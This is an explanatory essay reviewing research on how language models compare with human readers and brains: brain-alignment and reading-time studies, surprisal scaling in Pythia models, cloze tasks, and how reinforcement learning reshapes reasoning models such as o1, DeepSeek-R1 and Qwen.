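In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) estimated how much each word in a passage influenced a model's prediction of the next word, and how much it influenced the prediction of brain activity. They used the same *Harry Potter* scans, a second set of scans from people following stories from the *Moth Radio Hour*, and five models with between 1 and 2 billion weights.

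They then listed the most influential words for each task, stopping when the words accounted for a set share of the total influence. To measure the overlap, they divided the number of words that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. For example, two lists of ten words with three in common contain 17 different words, so their overlap is 3/17, or about 0.18. When the lists covered up to 10% of the total influence, the measured overlap was only about 0.1 to 0.2, still more than chance would produce.

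Predicting the next word depended heavily on grammatical cues and on words at the very beginning and end of the passage. Predicting brain activity depended more on meaning and on the story, including characters' names and actions. The difference appeared in several kinds of neural network, so the transformer architecture probably isn't the cause.

Some difference was inevitable, however, because each *Harry Potter* scan covered two seconds, or four words, and blood flow responds slowly to brain activity. Predicting a scan therefore requires information about several words, whereas predicting the next word may require only a few nearby clues. The main results held when the researchers combined fewer scans, but even one scan covers more than a single word.

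In Proietti and colleagues' study, the formula for brain activity used information that the models had acquired through next-word prediction, but used it differently. They don't conclude that the brain's and the model's representations are unrelated. On this interpretation, word prediction can explain where the useful information came from, even if the brain doesn't use that information to predict words.

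### Sentences with the same words in a different order

Ordinary stories make it hard to tell why a model matches the brain. Two sentences about different topics contain different words, so even a model that ignored grammar could tell them apart. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, avoided this by writing 108 sentences in six groups, where the sentences within each group shared many words. One sentence was "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and a swapped version might have the director bring it to the cameraman.

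Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner. For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's representations were, then calculated the correlation between the two measures. A positive correlation means that sentences with more similar representations in the model also tend to produce more similar brain activity.

Across all 5,778 pairs, every main type of model had a positive correlation with activity in the brain's language regions. The differences appeared in the 918 pairs from within the same group. The researchers also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. The results for these difficult pairs were as follows:

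| Source of the similarity scores | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the separate words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Words sorted by their role in the sentence | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the sentences | – | 0.838 |
| People's ratings | Close to 0 | – |

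Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and grammar into a representation of a sentence the way the brain does. The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The two approaches that explicitly represented who did what to whom matched the brain better, but their correlations were also small.

A language model can evidently work out the structure of a sentence, such as who brought the equipment, and use it in an answer, even if the list of numbers that researchers extract to represent the whole sentence doesn't reflect that structure well. GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than those of any other method, and the approach that sorted words by role used GPT-4 to identify the roles.

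On the difficult pairs, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity of other people reading the same sentences, so a low score on this measure can't show that a system fails to understand sentences as people do. The study also compared finished models instead of models that differed only in their objective, so we can't tell from it whether next-word prediction caused the mismatch.

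### General features instead of a shared objective

Antonello and his fellow neuroscientist Alexander Huth have proposed a different reason why language models fit brain recordings. To predict words well, a model has to learn features of language that are useful for many tasks, and the brain needs many of the same features to understand speech. A model that learned equally general features from another objective should then fit the recordings just as well, whether or not the brain has that objective.

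A result from the podcast study fits this explanation. Layer 22 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers best matched brain activity in the inferior frontal gyrus. The model's next-word prediction comes from the last layer, so we might expect the best match to be closer to the end if a shared objective of predicting the next word were the main reason for the match. Middle layers tend to contain more general information, which the later layers turn into a prediction.

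Further evidence comes from an experiment by Aw and Toneva, which López-Cardona and colleagues describe. Fine-tuning models to summarize stories improved their brain alignment but not their next-word prediction. Summarizing a story requires information about characters and events, the kind of information that Proietti and colleagues found important for predicting brain activity.

Some of the match between language models and brain activity may not depend on any training objective. Fodor and colleagues cite studies in which untrained transformers predicted brain activity fairly well. They also cite an analysis in which the meanings of individual words and the rate at which people heard them accounted for most of what transformers could predict. A correlation with brain activity is therefore weak evidence that models and brains learn in the same way, unless researchers have ruled out such simple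 causes.

López-Cardona and colleagues discuss a broader version of the idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, neural networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data develop increasingly similar representations as they improve, because they all learn about the same world. Brains might develop similar representations for the same reason. López-Cardona and colleagues think recent brain-scanning studies support this on the whole, though some results conflict.

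If they are right, brain alignment would be evidence of a real similarity between people and language models, but not that the two share an objective. This would support Alexander's argument that a training objective reveals little about how a system thinks, because different objectives would lead to similar results, though the models' methods could still differ from the brain's.

The case for general features is also incomplete. The models that learned to summarize had already been pre-trained, so the experiment doesn't show that learning to summarize could have produced the match without pre-training. A better test would train several models from random weights, with the same architecture and text but different objectives, and compare their brain alignment. If a model trained to tell original words from substitutes aligned with the brain as well as a next-word predictor did, a shared objective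 would be a poor explanation of the match.

Even that experiment would not show how the brain learns. Antonello warns that methods for predicting brain activity find correlations and can't establish causes by themselves. Recordings of fluent adults are especially limited, because a person could anticipate the words of a podcast however they had learned the language. To test whether people learn by predicting, researchers could teach them an invented language, control which words they can predict, and check whether they learn most from the words that surprise them. A positive result would be evidence that adults learn by predicting, though children might still learn their first language partly in other ways.

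## Whether better prediction moves models away from people

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. A model that gets better at predicting human text therefore may not become more like a person. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote it probably chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 before it can predict 89 with confidence.

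There are 21 two-digit primes. A model that can only narrow the first factor down to these gives 89 a probability of 1 in 21, for a loss of about 4.4 bits. A model that can factor the number has almost no loss. Training therefore keeps rewarding better factoring even after the model surpasses the people who wrote the list. Other text also rewards abilities that its writers lacked. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out, which the researchers could not have predicted. People also make mistakes without trying, but a model has to predict which mistake a particular writer will make.

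Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if such models thought the way people do. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that human life has no upper limit of difficulty either, since a more intelligent person can also predict better and achieve more. They added that the best possible score on a task is weak evidence of what a limited system will learn from it. For example, a model can reduce its loss on internet text for a long time without learning to factor large numbers.

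Defenders of the post read it more narrowly, as claiming only that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. Even this narrower claim can be tested. People have limited memories and can read only so much, so their predictions stop improving at some point. If a model's predictions keep improving, they should first become more like a human reader's and then less like them.

### How surprisal is fitted to reading times

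Psychologists can't observe a reader's probabilities, so they measure reading speed. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. Researchers then look for the numbers a, b, c and d that make this formula fit best:

reading time = a + b × surprisal + c × word length + d × word frequency

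The version of the formula in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) also includes the surprisal, length and frequency of the two previous words, because a difficult word often slows people down on the words after it. The researchers fit the formula with and without the current word's surprisal. The improvement in fit from including it shows how much the language model adds to what length, frequency and the earlier words already explain.

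A model that predicts words better than people do doesn't necessarily fit worse. If a better model halved the surprisal of every word, b would double and the fit would stay the same. The fit gets worse only when surprisal drops proportionally much more for some words than for others, while the words with the larger drop remain just as hard for readers.

Until about 2021, most studies found that models that predicted text better also fitted human reading times better. From about 2022, studies of larger models trained on more text found the opposite. Oh and Linzen reproduced both trends in a single analysis in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026). For language models of several sizes, each at several stages of training, they plotted how well the model predicted the next word against how much it improved the fit to reading times.

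They did this for self-paced reading of articles and short stories, and for eye tracking of newspaper editorials. In both, the fit first improved as the models became better predictors, then got worse. The early studies had used models from before the fit peaked, and many later ones used models from after.

In 2023, Oh and Schuler found that language models predicted human reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training, and less well after that. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training, up to 300 billion tokens. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports that the decline was not caused by passages from the reading experiments leaking into the training text.

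The decline also appears in predictions of brain activity. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, used surprisal from 17 models to predict two sets of brain scans, one from 78 people listening to stories and the other from small groups reading short passages. In both sets, larger models fitted the scans worse, although the trend was less regular than for reading times.

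### What models remember from training

Oh and Linzen attribute the decline to memory. Language models have much better long-term memory of their training text than people have of what they have read and heard. Their example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which continues with "Tupelo", a fact many readers never learned or have forgotten.

Suppose a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1 in 2 (a surprisal of 1 bit), while a reader finds it as unexpected as a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 (10 bits). *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an estimate that each extra bit of surprisal from GPT-2 adds roughly 2 milliseconds to reading time. At that rate, the predicted reading time would be about 18 milliseconds too short. Changing a and b can't repair the fit, because the model and the reader may agree about "city" and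 "born" and differ only on the name.

Larger models' errors in predicting reading times tend to occur on names and function words. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), the predicted times are too short for names and too long for function words such as "of", and these errors grow with model size.

Part of the reason is the amount of text. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also forget less. They sometimes memorise a passage after a few exposures, and researchers have extracted long passages of training text from them word for word.

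Human readers also differ in what they know. Oh and Linzen describe a study in which training a model on some biology and physics textbooks made it better at predicting the reading times of people with expertise in those subjects, but training it on too many made it worse. A specialist's expectations are evidently closer to those of a model trained on some of the same material, so part of the gap between models and ordinary readers is a difference in knowledge that also exists between people.

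### What models remember from the page

A transformer has a record of every earlier token in the text it is processing, up to a limit that may be thousands or millions of tokens, and that record doesn't fade, while human readers quickly forget exact wording. When researchers repeated a passage later in a text, models gave the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predicted those words much less well, and their reading sped up less than it would have if they had remembered the passage word for word.

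Memory also matters within a sentence. "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. By the time readers reach "ate", they often can't tell which of the three animals did the eating. They slow down there, but surprisal from language models doesn't predict how much. People also sometimes accept sentences such as "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" is singular, and models make this kind of mistake less often.

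Experiments that limit a model's memory give more direct evidence. Models fit reading times better when researchers show them only the last few words, or make them give more weight to recent words than to earlier ones. Oh and Linzen still describe the evidence for their explanation as "observational and preliminary", because most reading studies use ordinary text and don't vary what readers have to remember.

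Their third example of short-term memory, garden-path sentences, which lead readers to expect the wrong structure, is less convincing. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", most people first think the girl is feeding the lamb. At "was", they have to work out that someone fed the lamb to the girl. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal rose by only about 4 bits, which at 2 milliseconds per bit predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

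Oh and Linzen suggest that models may avoid the difficulty by tracking several possible structures at once. Suppose a model gives the usual interpretation a probability of 0.9 and the correct one 0.1, and "was" has a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The overall probability of "was" is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, for a surprisal of 5.6 bits. For a reader who had kept only the usual interpretation, the surprisal would be 10 bits.

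Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with models that predict both the words of a sentence and its grammatical structure. They limited the number of structures a model kept, from 1,000 down to 1, and compared its predictions with the reading times of 2,000 people. The predicted delays grew as the models kept fewer structures, but they remained far too short, even when the researchers removed every correct structure. In the invented example above, keeping only the wrong interpretation adds 4.4 bits, or about 9 milliseconds, whereas a delay of 300 milliseconds would require 150 bits.

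Timkey and colleagues conclude that people probably do something else when they hit the problem, such as going back over the structure of the sentence. If so, the delay does not depend mainly on how well people predict words, and a model could predict exactly as they do without showing the delay. GPT-2, a small model by current standards, also shows the mismatch, and an earlier study found it across models with different architectures, training texts and objectives. The mismatch is therefore poor evidence that better next-token prediction makes models less like people.

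### Whether reading times are the right measure

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest that reading times depend mostly on very simple predictions. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eyes need much of that time to prepare their next movement, so they often have to start preparing before the brain has worked out what the preceding words mean. A reader's eyes may therefore respond mainly to how common a word is and how often it follows the word or two before it.

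To test this, Michaelov and Levy counted words and word sequences in six large collections of text and compared the counts with eye-tracking data from 470 people. The frequencies of single words and pairs matched reading times better than the frequencies of longer sequences did. For single words and pairs, counts from larger collections matched slightly better, if anything. So more text makes predictions less like a reader's only if the system trained on it can learn more complicated patterns.

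They then examined three families of language models at different stages of training. The more closely a model's surprisal followed word-pair frequencies, the better it matched the time people spent on a word at first reading, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. In Pythia, the match to word-pair frequencies and the match to reading times both peaked at around 2 billion tokens. Something else that changes during training could explain the correlation, but the timing is what their explanation predicts.

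On this view, better models have moved away from whatever guides eye movements, which may be only a small part of how people understand language. Michaelov and Levy note that stronger models do better on other measures, including the N400, an electrical response in the brain 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears.

Kuribayashi and colleagues found something similar inside the models. They converted each layer's activations directly into probabilities for the next word, skipping the remaining layers, and tested how well the resulting surprisal fitted human data. The results below are for the same set of stories, which some people read at their own pace and others read in a Maze task, where readers choose which of two words continues the sentence. Higher numbers mean a greater improvement in fit and are comparable only within a column.

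| Layers | Self-paced reading | Maze task |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Middle fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

The early layers fitted fast reading better, and the late layers fitted the slower choice between words better. Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that inner layers of large models fitted human data at least as well as small models did. Large models therefore still contain predictions like a reader's, but they process them further before producing an answer. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that this comparison picks the best layer for each dataset without testing it on new data. With dozens of layers to choose from, one may fit well partly by luck.

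The best predictor of reading time also depends on what researchers measure. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times directly from a language model's activations. Activations from early layers predicted the time of a reader's first look at a word better than surprisal did, but surprisal was better at predicting the total time spent on the word.

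### Completing sentences

Cloze tasks measure people's predictions more directly, by showing them the beginning of a sentence, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and asking for the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights on 3,085 such beginnings, each with at least 100 answers from people.

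Larger models matched people's answers better, the opposite of the trend for reading times. The researchers also compared the models with statistics for sequences of up to five words. The models' correlation with these statistics fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights to 0.44 for the largest. People's answers correlated with them only weakly, at 0.18. A model that relies less on short sequences can therefore match people's sentence completions better while predicting their reading times less well.

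Even the best match was only moderate, with a correlation of 0.49. When about three quarters of people gave the same answer, the largest model gave that answer a probability of only about 25%. It ranked "swarm" first for the sentence about bees, whereas people most often wrote "hive". The match also got worse at the longest training times. Commercial models are far larger than any in the study, so the trend may reverse among them, as it did for reading times.

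### Brain alignment during training

If later training made models less like people in general, their internal activity should predict brain activity less accurately. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested this by measuring the brain alignment of eight Pythia models at 34 points in training, using five sets of brain recordings. They focused on the brain's language network, a group of regions that respond to language but not to arithmetic or music.

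Untrained models already had about half the alignment of trained ones. Alignment barely changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and peaked somewhere between 2 and 8 billion. After that it levelled off or declined slightly, although the models kept improving at word prediction. Up to about 2 billion tokens, alignment was closely related to both word prediction and the fit to reading times. Both relationships later faded, and in larger models alignment and the fit to reading times moved in opposite directions.

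Later training made the models' surprisal less like readers' difficulty, but their match with the brain levelled off, and on the whole the features behind that match remained. AlKhamissi and colleagues think these features mostly concern grammar, because the models' scores on grammar tests also levelled off early, at around 4 billion tokens. Their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning continued to rise. People use other parts of the brain for much of their reasoning, so the study can't show whether the later gains made models more or less like people in that respect.

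Larger models were not reliably better aligned when the researchers used the same number of features from each model. Otherwise, a larger model has an advantage because it supplies more numbers for predicting the recordings. López-Cardona and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hosseini and colleagues that found nearly maximal alignment after training on only 100 million words, about as much language as the 12-year-old in Oh and Linzen's example has encountered.

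### Similar predictions from different computations

In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three small models of similar size: GPT-2, a Pythia model, and RoBERTa, which learned to fill in hidden words. All three models' predictions correlated with people's answers in the cloze task. The final predictions of GPT-2 and Pythia were also very similar to each other, with a correlation of 0.92.

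The researchers then read predictions from each layer, much as Kuribayashi and colleagues had. In Pythia, the probability of people's answers rose gradually across layers. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, it changed abruptly at the last layer. Some of this difference may come from how the models store information rather than how they use it, since the method reads every layer as if it were the last. But GPT-2's pattern was closer to RoBERTa's than to Pythia's, even though GPT-2 and Pythia share a training objective.

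If two models can make nearly the same predictions in different ways, so can a model and a person. So the good fit of small models to human reading times isn't strong evidence that they read as people do, and the worse fit of large models doesn't establish that their internal workings have become less humanlike.

### How much of the divergence comes from the objective

The Pythia results are the best evidence on this question because the objective, next-token prediction, stayed the same throughout training. Each model's fit to reading times improved for the first 2 billion tokens and then declined. The objective alone can't explain this reversal, so most of the measured divergence seems to depend on how much text a model has learned from and how well it remembers that text.

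The objective still determines what a model learns from the extra text. It rewards every improvement in prediction, including those that depend on facts few readers know or on wording readers have forgotten. Yudkowsky is right about this, and the reading-time studies support the point, but not the stronger conclusion that models must end up thinking unlike people, since other measures improve or level off over the same range.

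Oh and Linzen also propose that the training objective could make a model's expectations narrower than a person's. Someone who doesn't know where Elvis was born may still expect a city in the American South, and so find several city names fairly easy to read. The next-token loss doesn't reward probability placed on similar cities, so a model that remembers the fact should concentrate its probability on one name.

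Jacobs and Grobol's results don't fit a simple version of this idea, because their models usually gave people's favourite answers too little probability. But most of the sentences they tested had several reasonable endings and didn't require remembering a fact. A proper test would train two models on the same text, with the same memory, and give one of them partial credit for words similar in meaning to the correct one. If that model fitted human reading times better, the difference would be due to the objective.

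Even without such a test, the gap is unlikely to be entirely specific to next-token prediction. A person who had read 15 trillion words and could recall most of them would also find "Tupelo" much less surprising than other readers do.

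## Whether reinforcement learning removes the marks of prediction

The Pythia studies kept the objective fixed and varied the amount of text. Reasoning models allow a different comparison because developers first train them to predict text, then reward them for correct answers. In Karpathy's view, this second stage should gradually erase the habits of a text predictor. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, McCoy and colleagues tested whether it still had those habits.

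### The retest of o1

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released as a preview in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Users couldn't read the reasoning, but OpenAI reported how many tokens it contained, so the researchers could measure difficulty by both accuracy and the length of the reasoning. They left out the tests with the most examples because o1 was expensive to run.

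The gap between scores on common and rare tasks nearly closed with o1. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. GPT-4 had almost never managed the second-letter version. o1's scores on common and rare versions of four other tasks were also close.

Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", and it sorted them into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did better with 13, the more common shift, when the answer was less probable. On ciphers and acronyms, o1 wrote far more reasoning for the rare version of the task than for the common one, even where its accuracy was nearly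 the same. On the other three tasks, its reasoning was almost the same length for both versions.

The probability of the answer still strongly affected o1's performance. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also did better on probable answers in Pig Latin, in reversing lists of words, and in swapping articles such as "the" with the word before them. In all four tasks, it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

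Rewards may teach a model a procedure that works for any shift, but the model still carries out each step by choosing probable tokens. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could also influence which line of reasoning the model chooses, if one that ends in a familiar sentence seems more plausible.

They think the teleological approach predicts this mixed result for a system trained both to predict and to reason. But almost any mixture of improvement and leftover bias would fit that prediction. The researchers had no copy of o1 from before its reinforcement learning, so they couldn't measure what the rewards had changed. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on the much stronger reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so we don't know whether "owl" is still harder for those models to decode than "own".

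### What rewards change in a text predictor

*How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple task to explain why rewards help a model that can already predict text. The task is to say whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. This is easy to do digit by digit, but it is very hard for a network to learn to give the answer straight away. The training text contains a few long examples that show the working and many short ones that don't. A model that predicts this text well reproduces the mixture, so it usually skips the working and guesses.

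Suppose 10% of a model's replies show the working and are always right, while the other 90% are guesses that are right half the time. If developers keep only the right replies and train the model to imitate them, the odds of showing the working double, from 1:9 to 2:9. After seven rounds the odds are 128:9, so the model shows its working 93% of the time, and its accuracy has risen from 55% to about 97%.

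These numbers are invented and the procedure is simplified. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simple kind of model, that training on prediction and then reinforcement learning works efficiently unless long examples are extraordinarily rare. They also find the same pattern in Llama models trained on mathematics problems. On this account, the model learns the method from the text, and the reward makes the model use it. The replies also get longer, although nothing rewards length.

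Larger models change selectively too. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the open model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. They measured how much each version's next-token probabilities differed from the original model's at every position in that version's answers. One version showed almost no difference at more than 98% of positions. The other, trained without the penalty for drifting from the original model, showed almost no difference at more than 83%.

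The researchers then had the original model answer problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Where its probabilities differed sharply from those of the less altered version, they used that version's choice of token. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, matching the less altered version's score. In the opposite experiment, replacing about 5% of the tokens in that version's answers with the original model's choices brought accuracy back to about 8%.

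The 98% figure makes the two models look more alike than they are. The unchanged positions were mostly ones where the original model was already confident, such as the rest of an equation it had begun, and any two competent models would produce the same output there. A single different word can also change everything that follows. Still, ordinary training on example answers changed many more positions, so reinforcement learning seems unusually selective in what it changes.

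Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find out what the important choices are. They used Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, and 120 AIME problems. After reinforcement learning, the model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times before. The researchers tried giving the original model these habits without any training:

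| Change to the original model | Problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Insert "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Use the trained model's token wherever the two models prefer different ones (about 4% of positions) | 18.4% |
| For comparison: the trained model itself | 19.3% |

Just starting an answer with "Alright" gave about a third of the benefit, probably because that word tends to introduce careful working in the training text. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule did harm. Such a rule inserts the word whether or not there is anything to check, whereas in one successful answer the trained model wrote "Wait" just after adding 404 and 405, which led it to check for double counting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. But words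 such as "Wait" made up under 3% of the replacements they examined, and three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, so much of the benefit remains unexplained.

### Whether rewards add abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test, described in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), gives each model many attempts at a problem and counts it as solved if any of them succeeds. Suppose the original model solves a problem on 1% of attempts and the trained model on 50%. The trained model does far better on a single attempt, but the original model has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so it already had the ability.

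Zhang and colleagues' models followed this pattern. In a larger run of the experiment, the trained model solved 19.8% of problems on a single attempt, and the original solved 10.3%. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% and the original 61.6%. Training had also made the answers less varied, so the trained model may have missed solutions that the original found occasionally. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so many of the correct answers found in 256 attempts could have been lucky guesses.

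There is good reason to expect a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach, because a model that never solves a problem during training never receives a reward for solving it. But a language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, so it could in principle produce any text. The limit therefore depends on whether training can turn an ability too rare to observe into a usable one.

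*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new, hard problems by making it more reliable at the simple steps they involve. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. In a test of 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly have failed every time and appeared unable to solve the problem. Whether this counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition.

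The experiments also conflict. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pre-training data, and another in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests that such conflicts often depend on how well the original model suits the task.

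By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This rules out the crudest version of the selection view, in which rewards only help a model retrieve solutions that people have written down. A subtler version could still be true, because a new proof can combine familiar steps in an order nobody had tried. The proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, since pre-training and long searches may have mattered too. Results from a model that solves fewer than one in five school competition problems on its first attempt also can't show what much longer training might add.

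### Whether reasoning models are more humanlike

Reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer, even though nobody rewards the models for matching human timing. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared how long people took to answer each question with how many tokens of reasoning the models wrote. They used seven types of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Within each type, models wrote more on the questions that took people longer. The pattern also held across types, with arithmetic taking the least effort for both and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another, taking the most.

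*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extended the result to choosing between explanations. It corrected for question length, because longer questions take people longer to read. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar relationship for decisions about which online posts to remove. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with invented words, where people's responses depend on patterns within the words.

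A correlation across problems may show only that hard problems take more work. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed some of de Varda and colleagues' data to see what happens when people and models get stuck. On the ARC puzzles, the correlation between people's times and the models' reasoning lengths was positive but weak, between 0.16 and 0.30. Among people attempting the same puzzle, those who solved it took about 27% longer than those who failed, and some of those who failed did very little work on the grid. The models' reasoning was longer in failed attempts than in successful ones.

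People evidently sometimes gave up, while the models kept writing. The comparison is imperfect because each model tried each puzzle only once, so the successes and failures on a given puzzle come from different models, and a weaker model might simply write more. The same pattern appeared in a set of intuitive problems, but on a third task, where each model made only five to eight errors, the result depended on the method of analysis.

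DeepSeek-R1 allows a closer comparison because anyone can read its reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave it 114 garden-path sentences, such as "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", and asked questions such as whether the secretary typed the memo. They also gave it clearer versions, with the memo mentioned first. R1 typically wrote 200 to 300 more tokens about the garden-path sentences than about the clearer versions.

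R1 also wrote more about the items that people more often got wrong, with a correlation of −0.54 between its reasoning length and people's accuracy. But the correlation was −0.60 for the clearer versions, so the misleading word order can't be the only source of the shared difficulty. R1 receives the whole sentence before it starts writing, so the length of its reasoning shows how hard the question is to answer, not how much a reader slows down at "neared".

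The researchers found a bigger effect with sentences that sound fine until one thinks about them, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did". On average, R1 wrote over 1,000 more tokens about these than about sensible sentences that ended "than boys did". Its relative effort therefore resembled people's. But people understand the sensible sentences without discussing their grammar, while R1 often wrote about 1,000 tokens on them, and sometimes about 3,000, returning to the same points and repeating whole phrases.

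More reasoning can also make a model's choices more like people's. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examined how models' choices are affected by the way options are presented, such as making one the default. With more reasoning, the strongest models were influenced about as much as people are. For GPT-5 facing a default option, even the low reasoning setting cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal one. The model may reach a human level of resistance to nudges by doing far more explicit checking than a person does.

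Other researchers question whether written reasoning measures effort. According to Wang, Hu (2026) objects that the text may be partly a performance, and Vankov and colleagues (2026) found that more reasoning barely changed accuracy in five of six tasks. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the reasoning can predict human response times even if the text isn't a faithful record of the computation. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but with it they give up the simplest explanation, that people and models go through similar steps.

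### Habits that rewards may leave

R1's long-windedness may be a product of its training. Marjanović and colleagues point out that its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format, so R1 was not penalized for extra reasoning. When they asked R1 to solve AIME problems within budgets of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, it wrote about 8,000 tokens regardless of the budget.

To test the reward's effect, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and added a bonus for staying close to a requested length. The model learned to stay close to that length, but it solved fewer puzzles than a version trained with the original reward. Stating the length in the prompt without the bonus did not make the model keep to it. This is better evidence than Karpathy's list of pressures because the researchers changed the reward and saw the model's behavior change.

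Training on mathematics may also encourage formal methods where people would use intuition. Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 to show two pool balls colliding in a series of pictures made of keyboard characters. It calculated velocities and directions, usually correctly, but the pictures it then drew were mostly wrong. A child who had watched a game of pool might draw the collision correctly without being able to calculate it. The researchers did not run the experiment with different rewards, so they can't tell how much of this came from reinforcement learning and how much from learning about pool through text.

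A reward for the final answer also leaves the reasoning unsupervised, whereas next-token prediction scores the reasoning too. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning affected its answer, and whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. If a model can already answer most questions without reasoning, the reward gives it little incentive to base its answers on the reasoning.

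### Personas under heavier post-training

If rewards mostly select among habits a model already has, the Assistant should remain a character drawn from human text. Marks and colleagues accept this reasoning, which is partly why they think heavier post-training could weaken their theory.

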